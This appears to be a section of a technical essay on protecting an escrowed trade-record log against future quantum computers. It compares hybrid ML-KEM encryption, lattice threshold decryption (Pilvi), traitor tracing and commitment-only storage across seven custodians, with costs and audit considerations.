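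National security systems have their own timetable for moving to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that one of its deadlines falls on 1 January. In early December the NSA told operators of these systems to speed up the move immediately. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also told them to remove several unapproved encryption methods. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

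None of these dates binds a private seller of pumps, and even the federal date is late for long-lived secrets. A record that must stay secret for ten years and is sealed with elliptic-curve encryption on the last day of 2030 is safe only if nobody can break that encryption before the end of 2040.

### Combining a curve with ML-KEM

The simplest defence is hybrid key encapsulation, which uses two methods at once. The sealer produces one secret, k₁, with the curve and another, k₂, with ML-KEM, and derives the record's symmetric key from both:

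K = H(k₁ ‖ k₂ ‖ both ciphertexts ‖ label)

An attacker has to break both methods to get K. The second ciphertext takes 1,568 bytes at ML-KEM's highest security level, ML-KEM-1024, compared with 32 bytes for the curve's ciphertext. The computing time is negligible.

Hybrids are harder to use with seven custodians because standard ML-KEM has a single key holder. One simple compromise is to keep TDH2 for the curve part and give all seven custodians the same ML-KEM private key. Outsiders then have to break both methods, and opening a record takes four custodians as long as the curve part is secure. Once the curve part is broken, any one custodian, or anyone who steals a custodian's copy of the ML-KEM key, can read every record.

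The stronger option is to divide K into seven shares with Shamir's secret sharing and encrypt each share to a different custodian's hybrid key. The threshold then still holds if either of the hybrid key's two encryption methods is broken. Each encrypted share takes about 1,650 bytes, so the seven add 11.5 KB to a record, about twenty times as much as with elliptic-curve encryption alone.

The proofs described earlier can undo this protection. Several publish d = gᵏ, where the record's symmetric key comes from *k*. A quantum computer could calculate *k* from *d* without breaking the custodians' encryption. Takahashi and Zaverucha's post-quantum proof avoids this by publishing an AES output instead.

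### Why lattice decryption shares need noise

With lattice-based threshold decryption, the custodians can still share one joint key, as they do with elliptic-curve encryption. In Regev's encryption scheme, a key share is a list of numbers, and a decryption share is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights taken from the ciphertext.

Suppose custodian 1's key share is (2, 5), with arithmetic modulo 17. For a ciphertext with weights (3, 1), the exact answer is 3·2 + 1·5 = 11. For one with weights (1, 4), it is 22, which is 5 modulo 17. Anyone who sees both answers can solve the two equations for 2 and 5. Real key shares contain hundreds of numbers or more, but enough openings would still expose them.

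The custodian therefore adds a small random error and returns, say, 12 and 4. The scheme encodes each bit as either 0 or half the modulus, so the recipient can still recover the plaintext by rounding to the nearer value. The custodian's error also has to hide smaller errors in the ciphertext, which could leak information about the key.

The usual solution is to make the added noise enormously larger than the errors it hides. Canard, Papon and Phan explain in *Lattice-based Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability* that this requires an exponentially large modulus, which makes every number in the scheme longer. Combining the shares also enlarges the errors. In the earlier two-of-three example, the weights 7 and 5 would multiply the errors along with the answers.

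*Pilvi* (Asiacrypt 2025) uses carefully chosen points for the custodians' shares and needs only a moderately large modulus. The designers must limit the total number of decryption shares in advance, though this limit can be as high as 2⁶⁰. In some earlier schemes, decryption shares grew exponentially with the threshold. Others were proven secure only against attackers who never saw a decryption share for the record they wanted.

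Pilvi's proof covers an attacker who sees such shares, as long as the number of shares seen plus the number of corrupt custodians is below the threshold. The published sizes cover committees of up to 32 members.

| Method | Added to each record | For 1,024 records | Who can open records if the curve falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDH2 on a curve | 128 bytes | 0.13 MB | anyone |
| TDH2 and one ML-KEM key that all custodians hold | 1.7 KB | 1.7 MB | any one custodian |
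| seven shares, each under a hybrid key | 11.5 KB | 11.8 MB | any four custodians |
| Pilvi | 14–58 KB | 14–59 MB | any four custodians |

A Pilvi decryption share takes 1 to 4 KB, while an elliptic-curve share takes 96 bytes, including its proof. Opening the three disputed entries with Pilvi would increase the total from 1,152 bytes to between 12 and 48 KB, which is still trivial.

For seven custodians, separate hybrid shares are the better choice for now because they are smaller than Pilvi and use standard parts. Pilvi's advantage is its joint key, which means custodians don't have to reshare every record separately. However, Regev's encryption alone lets anyone alter a ciphertext in a predictable way, so a system built on it would need a public validity check like TDH2's to prevent staged disputes.

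### Tracing after curves fall

Most threshold tracing schemes use pairings, so a quantum computer would break them too. Custodians who sold a decoder could then plausibly blame someone with a quantum computer. Canard and colleagues criticize the only earlier lattice scheme for needing a secret tracing key and for leaving a gap between the number of custodians who learn nothing and the number who can decrypt. A group whose size falls in that gap could learn something about the secret without being traceable.

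Their own scheme has an exact threshold and keeps the public tracing test described earlier. To make that test work on lattices, they shift each custodian's key share by a random list of numbers assigned to one letter of that custodian's codeword. The ciphertext's part for that letter cancels the shift. The scheme relies on lattices without extra structure, but it still needs the very large noise and modulus that Pilvi avoids. It works best for small groups, so it would suit a group of seven custodians.

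### Publishing only commitments

All these defences require a cipher to remain unbroken for as long as the records must stay secret. A more cautious design publishes nothing that anyone could ever decrypt. The log receives only commitments, and the custodians store the records.

The commitment must then hide its content from an attacker with unlimited computing power. A SHA-256 hash with a 32-byte salt doesn't hide it completely. If the hash behaves like a random function, then for about 37% of wrong guesses at a record, no salt produces the published value, and such an attacker could rule those guesses out. With a 64-byte salt, every possible record fits about equally many salts, so the hash reveals practically nothing. The longer salt adds 32 bytes per record.

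Pedersen's commitment, C = gᵐhˢ, hides its content perfectly. In the earlier small group, with g = 2, h = 3 and exponents reduced modulo 11, 400 pumps become 4 and 40 become 7. An order for 400 with the salt s = 2 gives 2⁴ · 3² = 6 modulo 23. An order for 40 with the salt s = 3 gives 2⁷ · 3³, which is also 6. So no one can tell from the published 6 alone which order the seller recorded.

But someone who knows that 3 equals 2⁸ can calculate the second salt and switch from one order to the other. A quantum computer could find the corresponding exponent in a group of any practical size. A hash with a long salt is better for the record itself, because the evidence has to remain reliable after quantum computers break elliptic-curve cryptography.

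The seller can divide the record with Shamir's method and send one share to each custodian. Three shares reveal nothing, whatever computers exist in 2040. However, the seller must send the shares over a network, where someone could record four of the connections and decrypt them later. Those connections should use hybrid encryption. According to Keegan Ryan, most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM. The attacker would also have to record the connections while the shares are being sent, whereas anyone can copy a public log years later.

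### What off-log storage costs

Each Shamir share is as long as the record. If records average 2,000 bytes, each custodian stores about 2 MB a month, and the seven together store 14 MB. A committee serving a thousand pairs of traders would need about 150 GB per custodian over six years, which fits on an ordinary disk.

To save space, the seller can encrypt the record with AES-256 and use Shamir's method only for the 32-byte key. An error-correcting code divides the ciphertext into pieces, any four of which restore it. Each custodian then stores 532 bytes per record, or about 40 GB in the same six years. The secrecy is no longer unconditional, because a thief who robs three custodians could read the record by breaking AES-256, but it doesn't depend on elliptic-curve cryptography.

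Availability is a bigger problem than disk space. With a public log, anyone can keep copies of the ciphertexts and each custodian has to preserve only one short key share, but in this design each custodian has to preserve new data every day. The seller must also reach the custodians whenever it seals a record. If each custodian is offline 1% of the time and the seller waits for all seven, about 70 of the month's 1,024 entries are delayed. If it waits for any six, about two are delayed.

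The seventh custodian then has to obtain its missing share later. If each share has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance that too few survive is 1.6% with only six shares, compared with 0.27% with seven.

Resharing also requires exchanging much more data. Six years of records from a thousand pairs make about 74 million keys. Each key requires 42 private values of 32 bytes, so the custodians would exchange roughly 100 GB every time they reshare, compared with little more than a kilobyte for one joint key.

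In return, deletion works again. If four of the seven custodians destroy their data for a record, no future computer can restore it from the three remaining shares. This assumes that nobody recorded the shares in transit or kept a backup.

### What the public can no longer check

If the log contains only commitments, the public can check when the seller committed to entry 702 and whether a later copy matches. The public can't check that an encrypted copy exists or apply the verifiable encryption proofs described earlier. The log operator should therefore require signed receipts from at least six custodians before accepting an entry.

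A receipt is of little use if the seller can send inconsistent shares. For the 32-byte key, the seller can publish four Pedersen commitments, one for each coefficient of the polynomial, which add 128 bytes. Each custodian checks its share against these commitments before signing, and the commitments never reveal the key. An attacker who breaks the curve years later could fake such a check, but the honest custodians will have finished theirs by then. The check doesn't show that the key opens the committed record.

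Drills also have to change. With a joint key, the auditor can test one record to confirm that a custodian's key share works for the entire archive. Here a custodian could pass that test and still have lost entry 702, so the auditor has to test a random sample of records. If a custodian has lost 5% of its records, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. The custodian can prove that it has the sampled key shares without revealing them, but the auditor also has to check the stored pieces against published hashes.

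A public log with hybrid encryption is probably enough for pump prices, and it keeps more of the system open to inspection. Medical files and other records that stay sensitive for decades should be kept off the log. If such records are already public and encrypted only with elliptic-curve cryptography, the log operator can stop serving the ciphertexts and keep only their hashes. That prevents new downloads, but people who already have copies can keep them in case they can decrypt them later.
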